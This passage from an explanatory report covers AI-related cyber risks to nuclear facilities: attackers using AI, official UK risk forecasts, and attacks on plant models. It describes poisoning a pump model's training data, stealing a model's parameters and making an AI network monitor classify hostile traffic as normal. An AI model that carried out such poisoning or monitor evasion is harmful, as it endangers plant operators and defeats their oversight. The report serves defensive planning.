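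Attackers have begun to use such help. In August 2026, during a series of attacks on water systems, American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a type of device common in infrastructure. The damage was limited, but in some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. Experts told Sabin that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers need to break in, but not fundamentally changing how they do it.

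It is harder to say how many attacks AI has caused. In October 2026 hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, and a wider wave of attacks across Europe followed in November. Researchers at the security firm Recorded Future believe the attacks were probably the work of an Iranian group that is building AI into its operations, or of an affiliate. But they have not independently linked the group's infrastructure to the refrigeration attacks or established whether the attackers used AI. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks international conflict has increased attacks on industrial systems more than AI has.

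### What British officials expect

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published in July, warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and reduce the skill they require. Pashby (2026) reports in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* that the Register's entry on malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites includes the same warning. The warning is about attackers using AI, not about attacks on AI models inside a plant.

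The harm in the official scenario is modest. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, told Pashby that the scenario involves no safety risk. In it, normal operations stop until investigators have shown that the systems important to safety and security are unaffected. The UK government's *Cyber attack* entry for civil nuclear, from an earlier edition, likewise assumed a controlled shutdown as a protective measure. By contrast, the "extremely unlikely" worst case for a conventional attack could include radioactive contamination outside the site, according to The Record. The guide explains that such scenarios describe the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials apparently consider a cyberattack that releases radioactivity one of those extremes.

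A learned model could make even the modest scenario worse. Investigators can compare a controller's code with a clean copy and restart the plant once the two match. If they suspect someone has poisoned a model's training data, a matching file doesn't rule that out, so the interruption could last much longer. A plant that can run without the model avoids this delay.

Milmo (2026), in *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, quotes a firmer forecast from the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, published on 3 November 2026. The Centre judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment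 for unlocking them. But critical infrastructure includes hospitals, food and banking, so the forecast is only weak evidence about the risk to reactors. Such an attack on a hospital's office computers would be enough to fulfil it.

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks between September 2025 and August 2026 and rated 80 of them as nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with one of four old methods: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not to change their goals.

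A plant that can install updates only during a planned shutdown is exposed for longer when attackers learn to exploit flaws faster. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the centre expects attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. Suppose a plant shuts down for refuelling every 18 months, and a vendor publishes a flaw and its fix at a random moment in between. The plant waits nine months on average to install the fix. If attackers need six months to learn to exploit the flaw, the plant is exposed for an average of four months. If AI cuts that time to a week, the average exposure rises to almost nine months.

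Network isolation can keep attackers from reaching such a flaw, but it may be getting harder to maintain. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, says so in a paper for the British nuclear regulator, and expects the industry's technology to change as plants upgrade or retire old equipment. Dragos sells protection against the resulting risks, but other sources describe the same trend towards connected plants.

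### How an ordinary intrusion reaches a model

Eggers and Sample point out that every usual route into a nuclear facility's computers can also lead to an AI system. Many attacks on models therefore begin with an ordinary intrusion. The pump model is particularly easy to reach because it runs on the business side of the data diode. Someone who steals a maintenance planner's password may be able to query the model, copy its parameters or edit the archive that engineers will use to retrain it.

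A rough calculation shows how the two threats multiply. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year on a plant's business network, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and one successful intruder in 50 goes on to falsify the pump model's data. The data would be falsified about once every 50 years. Now suppose AI lets attackers make three times as many attempts and doubles their success rate. There would then be six intrusions a year and a falsification about every eight years, even though the model is no weaker than before. Better passwords that halved the success rate would halve the frequency of both.

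AI could also help attackers along the other routes. Case Lackner and Zarka warn that it could produce better counterfeits of the certificates that nuclear buyers rely on when they accept parts. Such a counterfeit could accompany a tampered AI model as easily as a substandard valve.

Attacks on models can in turn make ordinary intrusions easier. Eggers and Sample noted in 2020 that most AI-based security products had been designed without considering attacks on the products themselves. An intruder who can make a network monitor classify hostile traffic as normal is less likely to be detected at every later step, including steps that don't involve AI.

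Better passwords and faster updates would not stop attacks that don't require breaking into a facility's computers, such as fooling a fence camera with a change of clothes or adding a sentence to a supplier's manual.

### Basic security first, or rules before adoption?

Some security specialists worry, with good reason, that interest in unusual attacks on AI draws money and attention away from ordinary weaknesses. Nearly nine in ten incidents at large British organisations began in familiar ways, and NRC inspectors found hundreds of deficiencies in American plants' existing programmes. Eggers and Sample cite work suggesting that properly securing the data would also prevent most attacks on models. A plant with one specialist free for a month would probably benefit more from closing forgotten remote accounts than from searching for readings that fool the pump model.

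This argument is strongest for a plant whose models only give advice and have several barriers behind them. It is weaker for a plant that doesn't know which models it has, because ordinary security work protects the computers in the plant's inventory, which may not include a machine-learning component inside a purchased product.

Case Lackner and Zarka argue for preparing early, with rules and guidance that account for AI. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that building AI into critical infrastructure almost certainly gives adversaries more to attack. Early rules would also cover the records that plants are collecting now, which may still be used to train models decades from now.

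Nuclear facilities may still have time to prepare. Dragos lists artificial intelligence among the threats to civil nuclear sites for 2026, but it groups the risks that come mainly from adopting AI separately, with those that might appear in 2029 or later. A few years is not long in the nuclear industry, where the NRC took 13 years to issue the first revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71.

The two positions conflict mostly over expensive measures. Listing a plant's models and recording where their training data came from cost little and also help with ordinary security. Adversarial training or a certified guarantee costs far more and is hard to justify for a model that only suggests which pump to open next. Autonomous control is different because designers choose the barriers around the model before the reactor is built. Rules that arrived after the first such reactors would have to deal with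 any barriers missing from the design.
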